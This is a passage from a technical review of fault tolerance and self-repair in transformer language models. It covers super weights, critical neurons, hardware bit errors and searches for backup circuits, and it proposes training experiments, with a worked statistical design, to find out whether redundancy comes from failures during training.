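An untrained network is a poor control for architectural redundancy because, although it has the same design as the trained network and has learned nothing, it also has no function to lose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network that assigns them all roughly equal probability has a loss of about 10.8 both before and after an attention head is removed, so it would appear perfectly fault-tolerant if judged by the change in loss.

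We can measure how far removing a layer moves the output even in an untrained network. If 32 layers write outputs of equal length in random directions, removing one changes the residual stream by about 18 per cent of its length. This is a useful baseline for passive tolerance, but it doesn't tell us how much function to expect a trained network to keep. A trained network may depend heavily on a small part of its stream, so a change of 18 per cent could destroy one behaviour and leave another intact.

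A better control keeps the learned function and breaks only the relationship under study. Gong and colleagues' experiments do this with matched sets of heads, and the vision model experiments described earlier do it with disturbances of matched size. Both controls test whether compensation is specific to what a component does.

Ahmad and colleagues used a similar control for the weights. They measured how well the output of a core neuron lined up with the input weights of a later component, then compared the result with 2,000 random directions in the same layer. The comparison shows whether a connection is stronger than expected by chance in a trained network of that size.

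None of these controls can show why training produced the connection. That requires a comparison network that learned the same task with the same design but under different conditions. The two small transformers in Rohweder and colleagues' study come close, but they were trained on different datasets and so also learned different things.

| Control | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Same design, random weights | The response depends on training |
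| Removal of other parts with the same amount of damage | The response is specific to the missing function |
| Random directions in the same layer | The connection is stronger than chance |
| Same design and task, trained with fewer failures | Failures during training contributed to the response |

Each control also needs several networks with different initial weights. If a researcher trained one sorting network under each of two conditions, and networks in both conditions had a 26 per cent chance of needing the second attention layer, then exactly one of the two would need it in 38 per cent of such comparisons. This difference would appear even though the conditions had no effect. When redundancy depends so strongly on the initial weights, a single pair provides very little evidence, so the relevant result is a difference between two distributions of networks.

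## Failures that trained networks do not survive

Changing one of a language model's billions of parameters can leave it unable to write a sentence, and for some tasks researchers have looked for a backup and found none. Such failures should be rare if training protects networks against faults in general. How much they count against the failure-driven account depends on which faults occur during training.

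### Early studies of faults

Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, agreed with Segee that multilayer perceptrons are not inherently fault-tolerant. Piuri analysed how an error in one neuron spreads to the next layer. A neuron that receives the input sum s has the output

f(s) = (1 − e^(−s))/(1 + e^(−s))

which levels off near 1 and −1. Suppose a fault lowers s by 1. At s = 5, the output changes only from 0.987 to 0.964, so the neuron hides most of the error. At s = 0, it changes from 0 to −0.46. Whether an error disappears therefore depends on where the neuron happens to be on this curve. In Piuri's simulations, even single errors had a considerable effect on the results.

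Piuri also retrained the damaged networks with the fault still present. This reduced the error but did not eliminate it, so the remaining parts can't always make up for a fault, even after retraining.

Tolerance also depends on the type of fault. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, damaged the weights of trained networks in which each input activates several overlapping cells and the output is the sum of their weights. More generalisation made the networks less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to saturated weights, which are stuck at an extreme value. A likely reason is that this design generalises by activating more cells for each input. Suppose the output should be 1 and the largest possible weight is also 1. With four weights of 0.25, losing one lowers the output by 0.25, and one stuck at 1 raises it by 0.75. With ten weights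 of 0.1, losing one lowers the output by 0.1, but one stuck at 1 raises it by 0.9. Spreading the output over more parts can therefore protect a network against parts that stop contributing while making it more vulnerable to parts that give a wrong signal.

*Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) describes the early findings as sometimes contradictory. One study it cites found that a network of a different design could lose up to 40 per cent of its parts. The paper also adopts Carter's distinction between operational fault tolerance, which concerns faults that occur after fault-free training, and learning fault tolerance, which concerns faults during training. Deletion experiments on language models measure operational fault tolerance.

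### Single weights and small groups of neurons

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single parameter can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. The paper calls these parameters super weights. They are in the last matrix of an MLP layer, which writes the layer's output to the residual stream, and they produce rare, extremely large values in that stream.

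Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set the known super weights to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on four-choice science questions, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
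| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |

Whether a network survives a fault depends partly on the measure. OLMo-7B still answered most questions correctly, although its perplexity was about 42,000, equivalent to guessing evenly among that many tokens. Each question only requires choosing among four given answers, so a model can pass the test and still be unable to produce text.

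Subramanian and colleagues also removed the largest weights from five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But Yu and colleagues identify super weights by the activations they produce, not by their size, so Subramanian and colleagues may have missed them. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, does collapse when it loses 11 neurons.

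Qin and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 neurons. Three of the largest models then scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

The collapse was usually sudden. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74 per cent after losing one critical neuron and 46 per cent after losing two. After losing the third, the probability was 0.0005 per cent. Some of this suddenness comes from the method, which stops at the first neuron that takes the damage past the threshold. But in two Llama models, Qin and colleagues also tested every subset of the four critical neurons:

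| Neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

These results are evidence of redundancy as well as fragility, because any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model working. In the smaller model, the increases in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from removing each neuron alone add up to 0.09, while removing all four together raises the loss by 11.4. Qin and colleagues suggest that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but in such a circuit, losing one neuron should disable the whole group.

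Normalisation could produce this pattern without a backup that responds to damage. Suppose the ordinary part of the residual stream has length 10 and four neurons each add a value of 500 in a separate dimension. The stream then has a length of about 1,000, and normalisation shrinks the ordinary part to 1 per cent of the total. With only one neuron left, the ordinary part is still only 2 per cent. With none left, it makes up the whole stream, and later layers receive a completely different input. It is unclear whether this happened in the Llama models. Removing the neurons with the largest activations did much less damage in the 70-billion-parameter models, so large values alone do not make a neuron critical.

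Language models can perform well without very large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. In the usual pre-norm design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Adding another normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation to 520 and the perplexity to 9.8. Replacing normalisation with a function that limits each value separately reduced the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0.

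Sun and colleagues did not damage their models, so we don't know whether those with smaller activations would survive the loss of any single weight. If they survived, ordinary training would have left the pre-norm models with a fatal weakness that a design change could remove without worsening their predictions. This would be evidence against a general pressure towards fault tolerance, but not against protection from particular failures.

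Models that divide their MLP layers into many "experts", and use only a few for each token, can have similar weak points. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts significantly reduces output quality. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a post on Ceramic's company blog, describes a small experiment that zeroed candidate super weights in several such models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. Wesel suggests that the others are less vulnerable because training penalises uneven use of the experts, but did not test this. If Wesel is right, the penalty made these models more robust without any component failing during training.

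### Random hardware errors

Unlike an ablation, a hardware fault can make a weight much larger. In a common 16-bit number format, changing the leading bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768 and a weight of 1 into infinity, while changing the last bit turns 0.5 into 0.5005. Most random bit errors are therefore much milder than the worst ones, so a network can tolerate nearly all of them and still fail on a few.

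A backup that replaces a missing signal does not protect against a huge false one. If a faulty component writes 3,000 to a stream of magnitude 10, normalisation shrinks everything else, including the backup's contribution, to about 0.3 per cent of the total. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which simulates bit errors in a model's stored weights, warns that infinite or undefined values can spread through the attention and MLP layers.

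Studies of hardware errors also differ in the faults they simulate. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes that error-correcting memory protects the weights, so it introduces temporary errors into the calculations instead. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) alters the instructions that the processor carries out and records whether the output stays the same, the output changes without warning, or the program crashes. It counts a change in even one token as an error, whether the change is harmless rewording or a total collapse. This error rate can't show whether a network compensates for part of the damage. Testing that would require comparing the logits with and without the fault.

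### A search for a second circuit

Fatal weights and neurons affect almost everything a model does. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has a backup for one ability, predicting whether the next noun is animate. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a thing or an event. They measured this ability as the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

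Punzo and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on the score, then copied them from the "inspected" run into the "flooded" run. The circuit was the smallest set they tested that restored at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two runs. These circuits contained between 2 and 13 per cent of the connections.

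The opposite test replaced the values of the 20 highest-ranked connections in the "inspected" run with those from the "flooded" run. This left only 1 to 6 per cent of the difference. Replacing 20 other connections always left at least 58 per cent.

They then removed the whole circuit and searched the remaining connections for a replacement, but the best one restored less than 0.05 per cent of the difference. When they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement restored less than 6 per cent. In the name task, by contrast, GPT-2 small kept most of its preference for the correct name after losing its three name movers. The same model can evidently have backups for one task but no obvious backup for another.

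Punzo and colleagues caution that their search does not rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that would appear only with a different measure or different sentences. A shared early step could also hide a backup. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in the circuit. If a backup in a later layer also needs that MLP's output, removing the connection disables both routes. This would resemble the LayerDrop model's failure when it lost all its early layers.

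The type of damage matters here too, because replacing a connection's value with its value from the other sentence gives later components evidence for the wrong verb, rather than no evidence. Head 10.6 in GPT-2 small may respond when name movers are missing but not when their names are exchanged, and a backup for animacy could behave the same way. The study is good evidence against a compact second route that works under this kind of replacement, but weaker evidence against backups in general.

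### Do induction heads have backups?

Rushing and Nanda remarked that induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. Gong and colleagues found useful additional induction heads using conditional co-ablation. These findings are compatible because a network can have several heads that perform the same function without any of them compensating when another is removed.

The induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small network worked in parallel. Heads that only add their effects show no self-repair when one is removed, but a circuit that includes all of them accounts for more of the network's answer than a circuit that includes only some.

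This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because such heads would also score zero in conditional co-ablation. But a head can matter more after another is removed without producing any overall self-repair. Suppose removing the first head directly lowers the logit by 1.0, and the second head's contribution then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the removal also lowers the logit by 0.2 because other later components depended on the first head's output, the logit still falls by the full 1.0, so the self-repair is zero.

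The methods also measure different outcomes. Self-repair concerns the logit of the correct token, while conditional co-ablation measures changes in all the logits, so a head could score highly on the latter without helping the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda's remark was anecdotal. They also removed one head at a time, so they could have missed a response that appears only when several induction heads are missing. To test whether the additional heads compensate, researchers could remove the main induction heads and measure how much worse the answer gets when the additional heads are frozen at their values from the intact network.

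### Protection against which failures?

A defender of the failure-driven account can reply that training should protect a network only against failures that occur during training, so a fatal super weight is unsurprising. The reply is reasonable, especially for single weights. If a model had 7 billion weights and one weight, chosen at random, failed on each training pass, a weight whose failure raised the error by 8 would add only about 0.000000001 to the average error. Training would put almost no pressure on the network to develop a backup for that weight.

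Ordinary training updates are also unlikely to delete a super weight. Super weights in OLMo-1B have an average magnitude of about 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.0001, an optimiser such as Adam would typically need about 2,000 steps in the same direction to bring such a weight to zero. Subramanian and colleagues also argue that the loss has especially high curvature with respect to these weights, so adaptive optimisers change them less.

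However, the same reasoning is also a problem for natural dropout, because small updates do not obviously disable whole attention layers. If the conjecture is right, researchers who measure the effect of individual updates should find such breakdowns. The conjecture also predicts that, among equally useful components, those that break more often will have stronger backups, and that these backups will work best against the kind of damage updates cause. If researchers infer the breakdowns only from the backups that the breakdowns are supposed to explain, no pattern of fragility could count against the conjecture.

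The prediction is more definite when training includes deliberate failures. If dropout independently disabled each neuron on one pass in ten, any neuron the network could not work without would cause failure on a tenth of all passes, and training should remove that weakness if the network can. If the network failed only when all four neurons in a group were missing, that would happen on just one pass in 10,000, so the weakness could more easily remain.

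The reply is harder to defend for GPT-2 small because dropout does not specifically target name movers. If animacy really has no backup in that model, differences in the dropout rate are unlikely to explain why names have one. The failure-driven account would need the further assumption that some functions are easier to duplicate than others, which we would also expect under the by-product account.

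## Experiments that would separate learned from incidental redundancy

The three accounts differ on what happened during training, so telling them apart requires changing the training. This is practical with small transformers, which a laboratory can train dozens of times. The five experiments below are proposals. Researchers have done related work for several of them, but those studies mostly measured something other than self-repair.

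Comparing existing models would take less compute, but the results are hard to interpret. GPT-Neo, for example, is about the same size as GPT-2 small. In the online discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a commenter recalls that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout, and the discussion also mentions that the model seems to have some backup heads. It is unclear whether this shows that backups do not need dropout, because the post describes GPT-Neo as doing the name task by combining MLPs, so its heads may not have the same jobs as those of GPT-2 small.

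### Measuring self-repair in different networks

Each experiment compares networks with different weights, and a difference in how well they predict text can look like a difference in redundancy. Self-repair in logits can grow as a network improves at a task, as it did when Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small. Failures during training may also slow learning. Researchers should therefore compare checkpoints at which the intact networks have the same loss on new text. The loss should also match on the tokens where the component matters, since two networks can have the same average loss even if only one is good at the task under study.

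When networks are compared at equal loss, those that learn more slowly have had more updates, and extra updates can strengthen a circuit. Repeating the comparison at equal numbers of updates would help. A difference that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to come from either the loss or the length of training.

Logits can be larger in one network than in another, so the outcome should be a share:

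repair share = 1 − (drop in the answer's logit)/(drop in the component's direct effect)

If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, the repair share is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. Both drops should be summed over many tokens before dividing, because dividing token by token often gives extreme values, as Rushing and Nanda warn. Suppose a head has direct effects of 1 and 0.01 on two tokens, and self-repair of 0.5 and 0.1. The per-token shares are 0.5 and 10, which average 5.25, but the share calculated from the totals is 0.6 / 1.01, or about 0.59.

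Normalisation can also create a false difference, because the repair it causes grows with the logit. Training that only made the network more confident would therefore seem to have added redundancy. To prevent this, researchers can freeze the normalisation scales at their values in the intact network. They should also report results without frozen scales, since rescaling is part of how the network responds to damage.

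One type of ablation is not enough, because the same ablation can disturb one network more than another. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, zeroing a neuron is a larger disturbance if training has brought the neuron's activations on a true statement and its false partner closer together, whereas swapping in the activation from the partner statement gives a dose of −1 in every network. A network trained with zeroed heads may also handle zero ablation well and other kinds of damage badly, because it was repeatedly exposed to zeroing during training.

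Finally, researchers should separate backups from weaker opposition. For each later component, they can divide the change in its contribution to the logit into two parts:

new support = max(after, 0) − max(before, 0)

released opposition = min(after, 0) − min(before, 0)

A component that goes from −0.3 to 0.2 has changed by 0.5, of which 0.3 is reduced opposition and 0.2 is added support. The two parts always add up to the whole change.

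### Failures in one group of components

To test directly whether failures during training cause backups to form, researchers could disable one group of heads at random moments during training and leave an equally important group alone. After training, they would ablate each group and compare the repair shares. If failures cause backups to form, the group disabled during training should have stronger backups. If redundancy comes only from other uses or from the architecture, which group was disabled should make no difference.

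Ordinary dropout cannot provide this comparison, because it disrupts the whole network and has other effects. In a discussion of toy autoencoders, *superposition and dropout* suggests that dropout varies the direction representing each feature, so the network can't pack its features as tightly. This change should affect both groups of heads, whereas protection should be stronger for the group that failed.

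The main confound is that the network may learn to rely less on the unreliable heads, which would leave little for a backup to replace. This is especially likely if the failures begin before the heads have acquired their roles. Starting the failures later reduces the risk, and measuring the group's direct effect at the end of training shows whether the heads still perform their role.

*Scheduled DropHead* has already applied head failures to separate types of attention in a translation model. The failures improved translations more when applied to attention within the source text or from the translation to the source than when applied elsewhere, but the study did not look for backups.

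Even a positive result would leave open whether components fail often enough in ordinary training to have the same effect.

### Fewer natural failures

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates sometimes break components. Researchers could look for such breakdowns by restoring one component's old weights after an update and measuring the loss on a fixed sample of text:

harm = loss after the update − loss with the component's old weights restored

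If the harm is positive, the update made that component worse for the network. The harm is easier to interpret as a fraction of the damage from ablation. For example, if ablating a head raises the loss by 0.10 and updating it raises the loss by 0.06, the update did 60 per cent as much damage as ablation. One could count anything above 50 per cent as a failure.

*Copying Before Suppression* used a related method over much longer intervals of training. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name in the name task, choosing "John" instead of "Mary". Transplanting a head's mature weights into an early checkpoint recovered 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement in the correct name's lead seen by the end of training. Swapping individual heads between checkpoints can therefore be informative, but detecting natural dropout would require swaps between consecutive updates.

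Finding no failures would still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of 10,000 independent updates broke a given component, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. They would also need to record how long any breakdown lasted, because a component that stays broken for 50 updates affects training far more than one that recovers at once.

The next experiment would make failures rarer, perhaps with smaller update steps, larger batches or averaged weights. Training would have to continue from the averaged weights at regular intervals, because if the weights were averaged only at the end, the failures would already have occurred. If natural failures built the backups, self-repair should fall even when the final loss is the same. Under the by-product and architectural accounts, it should not change.

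However, smaller steps could also reduce redundancy without involving failures, because in Kim and Lee's theory large steps alone spread work over parallel paths. Those paths do not respond to one another, so measuring the repair share as well as the damage would help separate the explanations, though perhaps not completely.

A cleaner method would keep the step size and cancel only the harmful updates. After each update, the researchers would test every head and restore the old weights of any head that had failed. In control runs, they would cancel the same number of updates, matched in size, to heads that had not failed. If self-repair fell in the treated runs but not in the control runs, natural failures during training would be the likely cause of self-repair.

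This would be feasible in a small network. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training step. With 32 heads and a test sample a tenth the size of a training batch, the checks would add the computation of about 32 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 1.07 training steps per update, roughly doubling the total.

### Removing a backup's other uses

According to the by-product account, a backup exists because the component is useful elsewhere. To test this, researchers would take a trained network with a known backup head and find the training tokens for which that head matters most while the primary component works. They would then continue training with those tokens excluded from the loss but kept as context. A control run would exclude the same number of randomly chosen tokens from the loss.

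A backup maintained by its other uses should fade, while one maintained by failures should survive as long as the failures continue. Passive tolerance due to the architecture should not change. The test may have to run for tens of thousands of updates to give unused weights time to decay.

The closest precedent is Hapax, a training method that ignores the loss on every token the model could predict by copying from an earlier matching passage. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used it to train language models with 1 billion parameters in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, excluding 31.7 per cent of tokens from the loss. The Hapax model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66 per cent lower than after ordinary training.

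Their control shows that the choice of tokens mattered. After 5,000 updates, accuracy on the random sequences was 93.7 per cent with ordinary training, 93.5 per cent when the researchers ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, and 13.3 per cent with Hapax. But the main results come from a single run per method, and the researchers did not measure backups. Hapax also weakened copying in general, while the proposed experiment would have to remove the backup's other uses and leave the primary component's job intact.

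Removing most of a backup's other uses may not be enough to make it disappear. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to individual heads in small Pythia models. Ignoring up to 10 per cent of the examples, chosen for their influence on induction heads, suppressed or delayed these heads, while ignoring random examples had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar scores. In one test, induction heads still developed noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the examples.

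Different induction heads also shared many of their influential examples. If a backup and its primary component learn from the same examples, removing the backup's training signal will weaken both. Near-matches can also leave some of the signal in place. Şahin and colleagues point out that the tokens for "National" with and without a leading space have similar representations, so a model can learn copying from one to the other. When they also ignored such near-matches, accuracy on the random sequences was 89 per cent below the ordinary model's, but the method then ignored more than half of all tokens.

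An artificial language would make this easier to control. For example, one type of sentence could require the network to look up a name, and another type a colour. Researchers could find heads that look up colours and also serve as backups for names, then stop training the network on the colour sentences.

Another problem is that the backup receives a small gradient for contributing to the name task even when the primary component works. One solution is to exclude name tokens from the loss once their probability exceeds, say, 0.9. The remaining name tokens would include both cases where the primary component has failed and cases it handles badly even when intact. Researchers would have to count these separately, because either kind can maintain a backup.

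Researchers should also define equal loss more narrowly here, as equal loss on name tokens and on tokens that both conditions include in training. A fair comparison can't require equal loss on ordinary text, because the Hapax model had not learned to predict repetitions. After 5,000 updates, its loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model.

### Raising the cost of redundancy

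Researchers could also make redundancy harder to maintain and see which backups last. They would first disable different groups of heads at different rates, for example one group on one pass in ten, another on one pass in a hundred and a third not at all. They would also measure how useful each backup is on other text. Then they could raise the weight decay in steps or train networks with fewer heads.

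If backups persist because they protect against failures, those for heads that fail often should last longest. In the gated toy model, a backup's strength is p/(p + d), where p is the probability that the primary component fails and d is the weight decay. Raising d from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the strength from 0.91 to 0.5 when p is 0.1, and from 0.5 to 0.09 when p is 0.01. If backups persist because they have other uses, their survival should depend on how useful each backup head is on other text. If the tolerance comes from the architecture, it should depend mainly on the size of the network.

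The main confound is that weight decay, besides removing useless weights, reduces the network's confidence and, in paths with three or more layers, favours concentrating the work in one path. A smaller network may also learn a different solution, as the sorting networks did when Gatmiry and colleagues changed the number of dimensions. The comparison should therefore include only networks that still reach the same loss and use the same kind of circuit. This test is better for ranking the influences on a backup than for proving why the backup first appeared.

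### Varying architecture and failures together

The effects of architecture and failures may also depend on each other. Failures during training may create a need for backups, but a network with no spare heads may be unable to build them. Testing this would require training networks with every combination of architecture and failure rate. The table gives invented repair shares for such an experiment.

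| | No added failures | Failures on one pass in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Four heads per layer | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Eight heads per layer | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Failures raise the repair share by an average of 0.20 across the two architectures, and the extra heads raise it by an average of 0.25 across the two failure rates. But failures raise it by only 0.10 in the smaller architecture and by 0.30 in the larger one. This difference of 0.20 is the interaction, and it means that training produces much more redundancy when the network has both failures and extra heads.

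Estimating the interaction as precisely as an average effect requires four times as many networks. If the repair share has standard deviation σ across seeds and each combination has n networks, the standard error is σ/√n for an average effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction.

Segee and Carter's fault training of two network designs is a partial precedent, although they measured tolerance, not self-repair. The main confound, which also applies to their study, is that different designs may not offer the same opportunities for duplication. Changing only the number of heads would alter the design less, but researchers would still need to check that all the networks solve the task in the same way.

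The column without added failures may still contain natural failures. If ordinary updates break components, some of the apparent effect of architecture could come from certain designs breaking more often than others. Researchers should therefore measure natural failures in all four conditions.

The next table lists what each account predicts in its pure form for the five experiments.

| Experiment | Failure-driven | By-product | Architectural |
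|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one group of heads during training | Stronger backups for that group only | No difference between groups | No difference between groups |
| Prevent natural failures | Self-repair falls | No change | No change |
| Remove the backup's other uses | Backup survives while failures continue | Backup fades | No change |
| Raise the cost of redundancy | Backups for frequently failing parts last longest | Backups with other uses last longest | Tolerance follows network size |
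| Combine architectures and failure rates | Failures matter wherever there is room for backups | Neither matters if the learned uses stay the same | Design matters, failures do not |

### A worked design

The experiment with failures in one group of heads is the easiest to control. It could use transformers with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer, and about 25 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. Researchers would train 12 of these models on ordinary text without dropout, each with its own initial weights and data order.

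Halfway through training, the researchers would choose two groups of three heads in each network. The groups should lie in layers 3 to 6, so that at least two later layers can respond. Removing either group should do the same damage, to within 10 per cent, and change the logits by about the same amount. The groups should also be at similar depths but matter on different tokens, since otherwise a backup for one could serve the other. The researchers could find such groups with the kind of random search Gong and colleagues used, then check the match on new text.

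Some networks may not have two suitable groups by that point. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) argues that the kinds of abilities such heads provide, including the ability to do the name task, arise randomly. The researchers should replace unsuitable networks before the failures begin. Discarding them afterwards could bias the result, because the failures might have affected which networks looked suitable.

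Each of the 12 networks would then continue training under three conditions:

- no added failures
- failures in group 1 on a random 10 per cent of text sequences
- failures in group 2 on a random 10 per cent of text sequences

A failure would replace the output of each of the three heads in the group with its average. All three have to fail together because if only one failed, the other two could cover for it. The researchers would train 36 networks, 12 in each of three conditions, with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They would compare the networks both at equal loss and after equal numbers of updates.

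After training each network, researchers would measure the repair share of both groups with frozen normalisation, using tokens selected before the failures began, and record how much the loss rises when each group is ablated. They would ablate a group by replacing its outputs with averages, zeros, outputs from unrelated text or outputs from matched text. The main analysis should use outputs from matched text, because this type of damage did not occur in training and is comparable in size across networks.

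The main statistic compares the two conditions with failures. For each starting network, let x be the repair share of group 1 minus the repair share of group 2. Then

D = ½ (x when group 1 failed − x when group 2 failed)

Suppose the repair shares of groups 1 and 2 are 0.60 and 0.30 when group 1 failed, and 0.45 and 0.35 when group 2 failed. The values of x are 0.30 and 0.10, so D is 0.10. Group 1 has the higher share in both cases, but this lasting difference cancels out of D. Each group's share is higher when that group failed, by 0.15 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 2, and D is the average of these two gains.

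If it made no difference which group failed, each D would be as likely to be negative as positive. The researchers can therefore compute the null distribution by taking the mean of the 12 values of D under each of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. If all 12 values were positive, no other combination would give as high a mean, so the probability of a mean that high by chance would be about 0.0002.

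The number of networks needed depends on how much D varies. With a standard deviation of 0.15, 12 starting networks would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13. A small trial should first measure this variation, because the sorting networks differed greatly in redundancy even under identical conditions.

A positive D could mean that the failing group gained backups, or that the other group lost some because the network moved its spare capacity. Telling these apart requires comparing each group with the same group in the networks without added failures.

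Researchers should also test whether the new backups cause the repair, by freezing the heads whose importance grows most when the failing group is missing. The measurements would take little compute compared with training. Gong and colleagues scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 48 prompts in 5.7 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, scoring 36 networks for two groups and four types of ablation would take under half an hour.

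| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The failed group does less damage when missing and has a higher repair share | Failures built backups for particular components |
| The failed group does less damage when missing, but its repair share is no higher | Other components share the work without responding to a loss |
| Both groups improve equally | Failures had a general effect, not a protective one for particular components |
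| The repair share rises only for the type of ablation used in training | The network adapted to one disturbance and has no general backup |
| The failed group's direct effect nearly disappears | The network moved the job elsewhere, so the test is inconclusive |
| No group changes, and the margin of error excludes a difference above 0.05 | Failures at this rate added almost nothing |

The last result would be evidence against natural dropout if ordinary training produced substantial self-repair with far fewer failures. It would not settle the question, because the added failures began halfway through training and earlier failures might have more influence.

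To connect a positive result with ordinary training, researchers would have to repeat the experiment at lower failure rates. Suppose that backups became stronger when heads failed on one pass in a hundred but not on one pass in a thousand. Natural dropout would then be an unlikely explanation for backups in these networks if ordinary updates left heads broken on only one pass in 10,000, but a serious candidate if they did so on one pass in fifty. In the second case, the obvious next test would be to cancel the harmful updates.

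### From small models to large ones

A negative result in a network with 25 million parameters would not rule out natural dropout in one with 7 billion. Larger models have more heads that could become backups, and they usually train for longer and with different batch sizes and learning rates. Any of these differences could change how often components fail or whether training can compensate for the failures. A positive result might not carry over either, because a large model may use many components for a function that a small one performs with a single head.

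Small models also can't have backups for abilities they never acquire. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that the ability to continue repeated text appears fairly early even in smaller models, so induction heads are practical to study in them. Factual recall of the kind McGrath and colleagues studied needs a larger model.

Published training experiments give some idea of how far results carry over to other model sizes. Şahin and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated their comparison at 2.8 billion parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters, but retraining at 1 and 7 billion was too expensive, so at those sizes they could only examine which training examples appeared influential. Running the proposed experiments at three or four sizes would at least show whether the effect of failures grows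 or shrinks with scale.

Measuring the rate of natural failures doesn't require a second training run, which makes it easier to do in large models. A developer could save the weights after every update during a few short periods of training and test later whether any update had disabled a head or layer. If such failures were common, researchers would have good reason to pay for experiments that prevent them.
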